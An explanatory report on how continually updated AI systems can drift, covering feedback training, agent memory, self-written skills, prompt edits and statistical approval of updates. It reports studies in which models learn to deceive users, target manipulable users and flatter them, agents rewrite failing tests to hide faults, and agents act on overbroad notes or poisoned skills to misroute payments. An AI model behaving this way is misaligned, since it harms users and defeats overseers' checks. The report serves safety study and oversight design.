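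Cursor could fairly reply that code that stays in a project is better evidence of quality than a heart, because broken code soon causes trouble. This argument is strongest for faults that users notice quickly and that show up in a measure outside the reward, as happened when the edit rate fell. It is much weaker for security flaws, because Composer typically receives feedback within an hour, while insecure code can stay in a project for months and still count as a success.

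### Learning to exploit a minority of users

More seriously, a model may learn to treat users differently according to what they reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, and had it give therapy-like support, book tickets, advise on risky choices and discuss politics. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers retrained the model using the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, then used the retrained model to produce the next round's conversations.

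When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking assistant's tool always failed, but users could not see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the assistant learned to claim that it had made the reservation.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable, meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging habits such as drug use or theft. Each user came with notes, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their habits while treating the others properly. In a variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only clue was the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red as exploitable. In another variant, the opening messages were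 identical and the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

Two remedies gave mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It also improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying to subtly talking users out of their trip, which the filter frequently missed. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly failed to detect the changes. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores matched the original model's.

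The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in practice. The simulated users were crude, and in the risky-advice role the researchers made harmful choices turn out well. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights, but did not test the models on real people, partly for ethical reasons.

In a follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the model can't tell which users want what. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

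The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This figure stayed near 34% when there were no validation-seekers and rose by 3–4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share. The model could still distinguish the two groups of posters as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with posters in both groups. Asking for honesty made no measurable difference. The increase was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who didn't ask.

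When users' goals were visible during training, the model behaved much more like the one in the 2024 experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of posts from users whose visible goal was validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. Hiding personal information from the model may therefore prevent targeting but spread a milder harm to all users. Zhang and colleagues also used simulated users in training, and their result covers only personal disputes. Their advice to audit and report the mix of users is sound for any system that learns from user reactions, because a change in who uses the product can change the model even if nobody edits the reward.

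### What limits on an update protect

Engineers have four main ways to limit how much a training step can damage a model's existing abilities. The one with the best evidence is the distance penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its earlier version. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, with supervised training on answers from elsewhere. The study trained a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. When both methods reached the same level of new skill, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better, even without an explicit penalty.

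Their explanation is easiest to see in a toy task where a network labels pictures of digits as odd or even, and any even digit counts as a correct label for an even picture. Supervised training may push the network toward "4" when it would have answered "8". Reinforcement learning rewards the "8", so the network needs to change less. Because reinforcement learning only reweights answers the model already gives, it tends to find a solution close to the starting model.

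The KL distance from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58% in the toy task. A team that wants to limit forgetting should therefore measure changes in outputs as well as weights. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why the relation holds or whether it extends to the largest models.

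A distance penalty can miss harm to a minority because it averages over users. If a model changes drastically for 2% of users and not at all for the rest, the average distance is one-fiftieth of the distance for those users. Distance also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a KL penalty, models trained with more validation-seekers sided with at-fault posters more often than other models equally far from the original.

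Replaying old examples protects only the abilities they cover, and sometimes only partly. Nie and colleagues kept data from the original Llama model's training in their training mixture, but their seventh version still scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for Llama. Its general knowledge score fell less, from 83.6% to 79.5%.

A third method protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

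$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the old value of weight $i$, $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old outputs depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Engineers calculate $F_i$ from examples of earlier tasks, so the method doesn't deliberately protect abilities missing from those examples. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, weight changes scaled by $F_i$ explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting.

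The fourth method freezes the original weights and trains a small added component. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a large table of weights $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are much smaller tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. Engineers can detach the component and recover the original model exactly, provided they have not merged the two and discarded the original. But a small component can still change behaviour a lot. Zhang and colleagues made a model side with people who had asked for honesty by training only a rank-32 component.

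None of these methods reliably preserves earlier safety training. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether language models kept old abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions and programming, but not whether they still refused dangerous requests. Their result also concerns skills unrelated to the new task, whereas user feedback can directly reward behavior that safety training discouraged. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model learned from its own replies, as Shenfeld and colleagues would recommend, but still began to encourage drug use within a few rounds.

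## Changes made through memory and self-written material

User feedback changes a model's weights, but a language-model agent can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Its output depends on everything it reads before replying:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid p, m, d, x)$$

Here $y$ is the output, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the user's request. The agent also reads the system prompt $p$, its stored material $m$, and any documents $d$ that its software retrieves, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines. The stored material includes notes about users and past work, and skills, which are procedures the agent saves for reuse. A company writes the system prompt and someone maintains the document library, but the agent writes its own notes and skills, and often nobody reads them.

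### One note, from creation to use

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested what happens when an agent carries a harmless note into a more serious task. In one case, a user asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead, with "no need to check with me". The agent saved a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", and mentioned deletions only as an example.

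In a new session, the agent received a request to apply the month-end payment settings, which sent about $1.2 million of supplier payments to an unverified account. Without the note, the agent raised the problem in all ten runs. With the note, it applied the settings in all ten without comment. A person could have stepped in at four points:

| Stage | What happened | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
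| Writing | One permission became a standing rule | Approve the wording, or narrow it to that deletion |
| Storage | The note stayed in a text file | Read, correct or delete it, or set an expiry date |
| Loading | Software placed the note in the new session | See which notes are active and switch this one off |
| Acting | The agent changed the payment settings | Confirm any irreversible action, whatever the notes permit |

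The last check is the most dependable because nobody has to predict how the agent will interpret a note. Liang and colleagues propose a similar check and suggest storing each note with the situation it came from, but they tested neither idea.

Overseers can't rely on reading the notes alone. A model acting as judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, but a note's breadth did not reliably predict unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, yet its notes still caused harm in most settings. A word-for-word transcript of the first session also raised the rate of unsafe actions by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from under 1% to 10–60%, depending on the test, compared with 35–81% for notes.

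Memory software may also merge entries. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that read two emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other granting a colleague £25,000. It summarised them as a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting either email would leave the summary in place, so each entry needs a link to its sources. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that such maintenance can change who a memory is attributed to and what the agent may use it for.

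### Easier to undo, but different for every user

Deleting a note from a system's memory, unlike deleting a training record, removes its influence from the next session onwards, because the note never changed the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that seven models made many unsafe choices when given a memory of past cases and none without it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, prefer to keep fast-changing facts in retrieved documents because people can inspect and version those documents.

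But deleting the note does not recover the $1.2 million, and the deletion has to extend to every summary and skill that drew on the note. The agent may also write the same note again the next time a user is impatient.

Private memory also causes copies of one product to diverge. Liang and colleagues had models write notes after users asked for kindness, or after users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them. With notes from the complaints, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. With notes from the requests for kindness, it missed the errors in 21.8% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 15.6%. Two coworkers could therefore submit the same report to the same product and get opposite verdicts.

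A supplier that tests a system only with an empty memory is testing a version that few regular users have. It could assemble several sets of typical notes and test the system with each. An employer could also keep its safety rules in a shared file that personal notes can't override.

### Experiments on harmful self-change

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. In one test, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, spent three rounds solving software problems and saving the strategies it learned. In another, models read invented histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. In a third, software automatically redesigned an agent's workflow to improve the agent's coding score. The fixes were short instructions, such as one to treat memories as references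 and decide independently.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of well-rated shortcuts | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Redesigned workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the fixes restored the original behaviour. The decline could also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. This result is based on only ten test queries, but it suggests that occasional checks could miss the moment when an agent changes.

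Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, asked whether prior training stops an agent's own experience from changing its behaviour for the worse. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on maths problems. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 from the score and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2, while a correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raises the expected score on a hard problem if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, but on an easy problem the increase must exceed 42 points.

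Skipping the tool was sensible on easy problems, but the model went on to skip it on hard ones too. After five easy problems, the version trained by reinforcement learning used the tool on 17.2% of hard problems, down from 57.3%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of the version without this training fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%, leaving it more accurate than the trained version. This is only indirect evidence about safety training, because the model lost a useful habit rather than a safety rule.

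In the second experiment, eight agents played a game where collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined. When four were enough, training against collusion cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7% at best, but the rate rose over three rounds as the agents saw collusion succeed. When six or eight were needed, early failures lowered the rate, often to near zero. Every agent could read the shared history, so a few agents' success changed the whole group's behavior.

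Newer studies use current products and more realistic tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings files to a server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the same script. The study tested 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and various methods of learning skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm while doing harmless tasks in a new session.

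Mao and colleagues also tested the most effective fix in these studies. A second model checks each new skill and may delete or narrow unsafe passages but not add text. When the agent later searches for a skill, the software ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. On OpenClaw, the fix cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also removed some steps that later tasks needed, so the researchers built a variant that first tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks. The variant kept the skills more useful but reduced harm slightly less.

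Harm can also grow without any malicious request. Al-Tawaha and colleagues put the same test questions to agents with increasingly long histories of routine work. As the histories grew, memory generally made a larger share of the answers unsafe, and summaries and wide searches of old material made the problem worse. A monitor that examined retrieved memories before the agent replied caught 97–98% of these cases in simulated medical and university offices, but judging by its scores, roughly half its alarms were false.

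In another test by Liang and colleagues, agents repaired ten outdated software tests and took notes. They then faced cases where the test was right and the software was faulty. With the notes, Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82.3% of cases, compared with 3.2% without them, typically by rewriting the test so that it passed with the wrong answer. Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, hid the fault in 5.3% of cases. But it wrongly criticised 53.9% of sound arguments when it had notes from users who wanted tougher feedback, so a stronger model does not remove the problem.

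None of these percentages estimates how often products fail in use. Liang and colleagues scripted the conversations, chose later tasks where the notes should not apply, and loaded the notes automatically, whereas a product searches a long history. In Mao and colleagues' study, nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, and all four agents ran on the same Chinese model, MiniMax-M2.7, instead of their usual ones. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose many of their questions because those questions had caused trouble in a pilot. The experiments do show that the mechanism works in commercial models and real agent software. Suppliers would have to use their own users' histories to measure how often it causes harm.

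### Models that write their own training material

A model can also write material and then train on it, which turns a removable note into a change of weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL that does this in four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, known as a self-edit.
2. A training run adjusts the model on those statements, using the small added components of LoRA.
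3. The adjusted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Further training makes the model more likely to write the kind of self-edit that led to the best answers.

A model with 7 billion weights answered 47.0% of the questions correctly after SEAL, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone and 46.3% after training on notes by the much larger GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of 40 attempts at eight puzzles, compared with 20% before it had learned to choose the settings well and 0% without any update. The researchers selected these puzzles because the model could solve them with the right settings. Models updated with SEAL also forgot earlier passages as they learned new ones.

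People could check the self-edit before step 2, because it is ordinary text. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug only for patients with healthy kidneys, and the self-edit leaves out that condition. The payment note had the same fault, but after training, nobody can correct the fault by simply deleting the sentence.

Reading a self-edit will not catch every safety problem. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on tasks they generated themselves became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Brief safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The updated model therefore needs its own safety tests before release, including on subjects the self-edit did not cover.

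The questions in step 3 matter just as much, because they define what counts as improvement. SEAL took them from an existing dataset, but Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could eventually write its own. People would then lose their main way of directing the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that alters the software around the model. Both projects limit self-edits to training data and settings, and a company adopting the method would do well to do the same.

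### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, which then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit dictated a specific response on a political topic, broke company policy and bypassed the review process for prompts. The Decoder reported that xAI restored the earlier version. The fault lasted only hours, but users were the ones who noticed it. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that the company did not explain how the person had such access or why the change at first went unnoticed.

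xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised edit once before, in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalled. Publication proved unreliable too, as the wording missing in July showed. xAI was copying prompts across by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each one automatically when it goes live.

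Prompts need the same change control as weights, and arguably stricter enforcement. Retraining a large model takes a team and a budget, so one person would struggle to do it unnoticed but could easily edit a prompt. The software that runs the chatbot should reject any prompt that lacks a second person's recorded approval or has not passed a fixed set of test questions. In an emergency, one person could restore the last approved version, but not write a new one.

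### Whether rules about models reach these changes

Many AI safety rules focus on the model and on tests before release. Goemans and colleagues argue that these rules miss "non-model gains", which are improvements from extra computing time per answer, from tools and surrounding software, or from access to restricted data. A developer cannot foresee everything its customers will build. They accept that rules for models will remain important, but want to supplement them with rules for systems, companies, agents and cloud services. Their argument also applies to memory, because no test of the weights would have revealed the payment note or Grok's edited prompt.

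Existing product law arguably covers these changes in medical products. The EU AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to the whole system, and FDA regulates the whole device, so a prompt or memory feature that changes a medical product's advice falls within their scope. General chatbots and coding assistants mostly fall outside both regimes, although most of the experiments and the Grok incident involved such systems. Even for regulated products, the legal tests depend on what the provider changed or planned, but an agent's notes accumulate through use.

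The columnist in Mint would instead hold deployers strictly liable for harm from models that keep learning, and end the developer's liability once it has built durable safeguards. That would make deployers careful, but it is poorly suited to harm caused by an agent's memory. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the models themselves turned single permissions into standing rules in their notes, and a business using such an agent may be unable to see those notes or change how the agent writes them. Liability for harm caused by a note should fall at least partly on the company that designed the memory.

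## Testing and approving updates

Retraining, user feedback, prompt edits and stored notes all produce a candidate version, and someone has to decide whether it should replace the current one. Each decision requires a fair comparison of the two versions. With monthly updates, the hospital makes twelve such comparisons a year, and its mistakes and the small losses it tolerates can add up.

### A test for one update

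An organisation that required every update to outperform the current model on every measure would reject most useful updates, because reducing one kind of error tends to increase another. Drug regulators accept a looser standard, called non-inferiority, for some new medicines, such as those that are easier to take than the existing treatment. The new medicine may perform slightly worse, but only within a margin set in advance. Fibresolve's second version had to pass this kind of test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) adapts it to software that keeps changing.

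Let $m_k(f)$ be the performance of version $f$ on measure $k$, with higher values better, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the margin for that measure. Replacing the incumbent $f$ with the candidate $f'$ is acceptable if

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f) - \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k \qquad \text{and} \qquad m_k(f') > m_k(f) \ \text{ for at least one } k$$

Suppose the hospital's current model flags 80% of patients who deteriorate and doesn't flag 94% of those who don't. The hospital allows an update to lower the first figure by up to 2 percentage points and the second by up to 1.

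| Candidate | Deteriorating patients caught | Stable patients left alone | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79% | 95% | Yes |
| B | 86% | 91% | No, too many extra false alarms |
| C | 79% | 93.5% | No, within both margins but better on neither |

Candidate C shows why the rule needs its second half, without which a supplier could keep releasing versions that are slightly worse in every way. Feng and colleagues point out that manufacturers have sometimes changed products for commercial reasons, for instance because competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

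Candidate B is harder to judge. In a month with about 100 deteriorating and 1,900 stable patients, it would catch six more of the deteriorating patients and raise 57 more false alarms. Some hospitals would gladly accept that. Setting the margins therefore means deciding how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each additional patient caught. Senior clinicians should decide this before anyone has seen a candidate.

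### Proving safety and failing to find harm

The hospital never knows a version's true performance, only its results on a sample of patients. Many release checks deal with this by blocking a candidate if the data show that it is significantly worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, explain why that is the wrong way round. Let $d$ be the measured change in performance, $s$ its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) and $\epsilon$ the margin. At the usual 5% level, the two rules for releasing a candidate are:

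$$\text{no detected harm: } d + 1.645\,s \ge -\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{non-inferiority: } d - 1.645\,s \ge -\epsilon$$

The two rules differ by one sign. A small, noisy test makes the standard error $s$ large, which makes the first rule easier to pass and the second harder. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a candidate is 20 points worse than the incumbent, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. The candidate passes the first rule 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time.

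The gap widens when a team checks each patient group separately. Teams should do this because a model can improve on average while getting worse for one group. Zhang and colleagues simulated candidates that were slightly worse than the margin allowed in one group and better than the incumbent in all the others, with 512 examples per group. With 32 groups, the no-detected-harm rule released the harmful candidate in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. Checking only whether the measured loss was inside the margin released it in 41%.

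The no-detected-harm rule did worse with 32 groups than with one because of a standard correction for making many comparisons. The correction reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of harm in each group, which also makes real harm easier to miss. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction because a candidate must pass in every group, and a harmful candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing in the group it harms.

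This protection takes a lot of data. Suppose the candidate is exactly as sensitive as the incumbent, but each version catches five patients in 100 whom the other misses. For an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, the hospital needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.10}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}550$$

deteriorating patients, where 0.10 is the share on whom the versions disagree. That is more than fifteen months of cases. Testing the versions on separate patients would take about 4,950 for each, so it is well worth running both on the same ones. A 4-point margin would need only about 390 patients, and several hospitals could pool their records.

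Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits and tested updated versions with only 35 to 37 examples of each digit. Every update failed, including some that were more accurate on average than the current model, so the procedure never replaced it. This is safe, but an organisation that gets the same result every month has in effect a locked model and could save the cost of retraining.

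A team that keeps adjusting a failed candidate and retesting it on the same data will eventually pass a bad one. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed, the chance of releasing at least one harmful candidate was 97.5%. Dividing a 5% error allowance among the 100 tests reduced that chance to 3.0%. It is simpler to choose one candidate on development data, test it once on fresh data, and keep the deployed version if the candidate fails.

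### New errors behind a better average

Even a candidate that passes in every group can still bring regressions on individual patients. Yan and colleagues, working on image classifiers in 2021, called them negative flips. Accuracy records only the balance,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{share newly right} - \text{share newly wrong}$$

so a gain of 1 point may come from 1% newly right and none newly wrong, or from 11% and 10%. A release report should give both shares, and a reviewer should read some of the newly wrong cases, since a handful of them may have an obvious common cause.

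Negative flips do extra damage when people have learned to work around the old version's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update which makes a model more accurate can make the people using it less accurate, because the new errors appear in cases where they have learned to trust the model. Suppose nurses know that the hospital's score misses patients on beta blockers, drugs that keep the pulse low, and check those patients themselves. Of 100 patients it should flag, the score misses 20 and the nurses find 15 of those, so the ward catches 95. A new version handles beta blockers well but misses some patients with kidney disease. It catches 83 on its own, but the nurses are still focusing on patients on beta blockers and find only 5 of the other 17, so the ward catches 88.

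Bansal and colleagues proposed a training objective that penalises new errors more heavily. With each release, the hospital can also tell the nurses which kinds of patient the new version handles worse. The nurses need time to absorb this information, which is a reason to release updates less often than the data would allow.

### Trying the candidate on live cases

Stored test cases become outdated, and developers gradually learn what passes them. Most organisations therefore also try a candidate update on live cases before relying on it fully.

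In shadow running, the candidate receives the same inputs as the incumbent, but nobody sees its output. This shows how often the versions disagree and whether the candidate is slow or crashes, without risk to anyone. It does not show how people would react to the candidate, and in a hospital it can mislead. Suppose each version catches five patients the other misses and, as before, treatment saves half of the patients flagged. Only the incumbent's catches trigger alerts, so the patients saved by treatment look like its false alarms. The five patients caught only by the candidate go untreated, and all of them deteriorate and count in its favour. In the records, the candidate would appear to catch 71% and the incumbent 67%, when both really catch 80%, so a somewhat worse candidate could pass.

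An A/B test avoids this bias because staff receive each version's alerts and the hospital compares patient outcomes. The hospital would have to assign whole wards at random, since a nurse can't easily work with two versions at once, and with a dozen wards it might wait many months for a clear answer. Online services have far more users, but they tend to measure what is easy to count. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) criticises A/B tests on business metrics because they are slow, expose users to the candidate version and do not establish whether its answers are correct.

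A staged release gives the candidate update to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Larger stages can reveal rarer harms. If $n$ people use the candidate and none suffers a certain harm, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. A test on a ward with 200 patients can therefore rule out only harms that affect more than about 1.5% of patients. A test on a chatbot with millions of users can detect far rarer harms, provided that someone is looking for them. Each stage needs a pass mark, a minimum length and a named person who can stop it.

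### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used all these kinds of evidence except a long trial before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in April 2025. It described what happened in posts on 29 April and 2 May.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

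Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try out a model by talking to it, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They mostly described a change in tone and style and did not identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' vague objection and released the new version.

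OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Roughly 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

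OpenAI admitted that the release had been the wrong decision and promised several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even if the metrics looked good.
- Some users could volunteer to test a version before its general release.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing would carry more weight.
- The release tests would cover sycophancy, and the company would improve its A/B tests.
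- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's A/B test was weak evidence because users could reward the same agreeable answers that had earned a thumbs-up in training. The good result therefore added little to what the training reward had already indicated. The expert testers' unease was vague, but it was more independent of that reward.

Testers also often feel vaguely uneasy about a release. Suppose one release in 20 is harmful, and testers feel uneasy about three-quarters of the harmful releases and a quarter of the harmless ones. Only about 14% of the releases that worry them are harmful, so a company that cancelled them all would mostly be cancelling harmless ones. But those releases are about eight times as likely to be harmful as the others, so it is sensible to hold them for a few days and find a way to measure what worries the testers.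 In this case, a test of how often the model endorsed users' bad ideas would probably have been enough.

Reviewers should also be allowed to reject an update that has passed the tests, but not to release one that has failed, as in the hospital's envelope. If they could release failed updates, the tests' error rates would become meaningless.

### How approved losses add up

Even if the test for each update is sound, performance can decline over a series of updates, a problem called bio-creep. If each candidate were compared only with the version before it, and a loss of 2 percentage points were allowed each time, twelve updates could cut the hospital's detection rate from 80% to 56%.

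Chance causes a separate problem. If all twelve candidates are unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{12} \approx 46\%$$

if the tests are independent. With three unacceptable candidates among the twelve, it is 14%. At 34 updates a week, the pace of Cursor's five-hour cycle, a week of unacceptable candidates would produce a wrong approval 83% of the time.

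Comparing every candidate with the original version prevents a gradual decline in performance, but it isn't always the better choice. Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies with a margin of 5 points on both sensitivity and specificity. In one scenario, the developer proposed a long series of slightly worse models, alternately losing sensitivity and specificity. In the other, the candidates improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better.

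| What each candidate had to be acceptable against | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, improvement then swings |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| The current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Testing against the current version allowed bio-creep in the first scenario. In the second, testing against the original version set too low a standard. Once the approved models had reached 80%, a version that fell back to 75% was still well above the original's 70%, so the policy approved about 43 versions, both good and bad. Requiring candidates to be acceptable against every version approved so far worked in both scenarios.

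This result shows a gap in the American advice to compare each update with both the original and the latest version. After a model has improved from 70% to 80%, a series of slightly worse updates could take it back to just below 70% without any of them failing either comparison. The hospital's envelope has the same gap. The hospital could close it by also comparing each update with the best version it has ever approved, which only requires keeping that version and running it on the same test patients.

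Stricter approval also delays good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who retrained on steadily growing data, the strict policy averaged 82.5% sensitivity over the whole period, compared with 92.2% for releasing every update. By the end the two were nearly equal, at 95.2% and 95.8%. The delay lowers performance most when a model starts out poor and improves fast, and has very little effect once the model has matured.

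### Spending a fixed error budget

An organisation can limit the chance of ever approving a bad update by setting a maximum total chance of error in advance and dividing it among the tests. The chance of at least one wrong approval is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, whether or not the tests are independent. If the tests' shares add up to 5%, the chance of any wrong approval is therefore at most 5%.

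Equal shares work for a known number of updates. For a system with no planned end, the shares have to shrink quickly enough for an endless series to have a finite sum. Two formulas in use give update number $r$ a share of $6/(\pi^2 r^2)$ or $1/(r(r+1))$ of the total. Both series add up to exactly 1. With a budget of 5%, they give these levels:

| Update | Equal shares for 12 updates | Share $6/(\pi^2 r^2)$ | Share $1/(r(r+1))$ |
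|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42% | 3.04% | 2.50% |
| 2 | 0.42% | 0.76% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 0.34% | 0.42% |
| 6 | 0.42% | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| 12 | 0.42% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| All later updates together | 0 | 0.24% | 0.38% |

Later tests are stricter, so they need more data. At the twelfth update, either endless schedule would require about three times as many patients as a single test at 5%. For the hospital's 2-point margin, that is more than 4,500 patients. The requirement grows slowly after that, but a hospital that collects 100 such cases a month would already have too few at the first update.

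Feng and colleagues limit the expected number of bad approvals within any 15 consecutive rounds to 0.2. Each test uses a share of this error budget, which becomes available again once the test is more than 15 rounds old. This keeps the tests practical but allows the total number of bad approvals to grow over the system's lifetime. No automatic policy they studied gave both permanent error control and fast approval of good updates, so they suggest combining automatic approval with a full review by human experts every couple of years.

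An error budget limits wrong verdicts but not the losses that the organisation has agreed to tolerate, so the organisation must also use a reference version that is either fixed or the best so far. Zhang and colleagues make the same point and suggest a cumulative limit on tolerated losses as an alternative.

### Proving no regression with few labels

Several methods published in 2026 aim to make such guarantees practical. Balachandran builds on the shortcut of labelling only the cases where two versions disagree. Software can find these cases without knowing the right answers. If the versions disagree on a share $\rho$ of cases, their accuracy differs by at most $\rho$.

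The procedure has two stages. First, the current and candidate versions both run on live inputs. If their disagreement rate is reliably below the tolerance, the update passes without anyone labelling a case. Otherwise, in the second stage, people label a random sample of the disagreements until the evidence shows either that the loss is within the tolerance or that the candidate is worse. The statistics stay valid however often staff check the results and whenever they stop. With ordinary tests, repeated checks make a false conclusion more likely.

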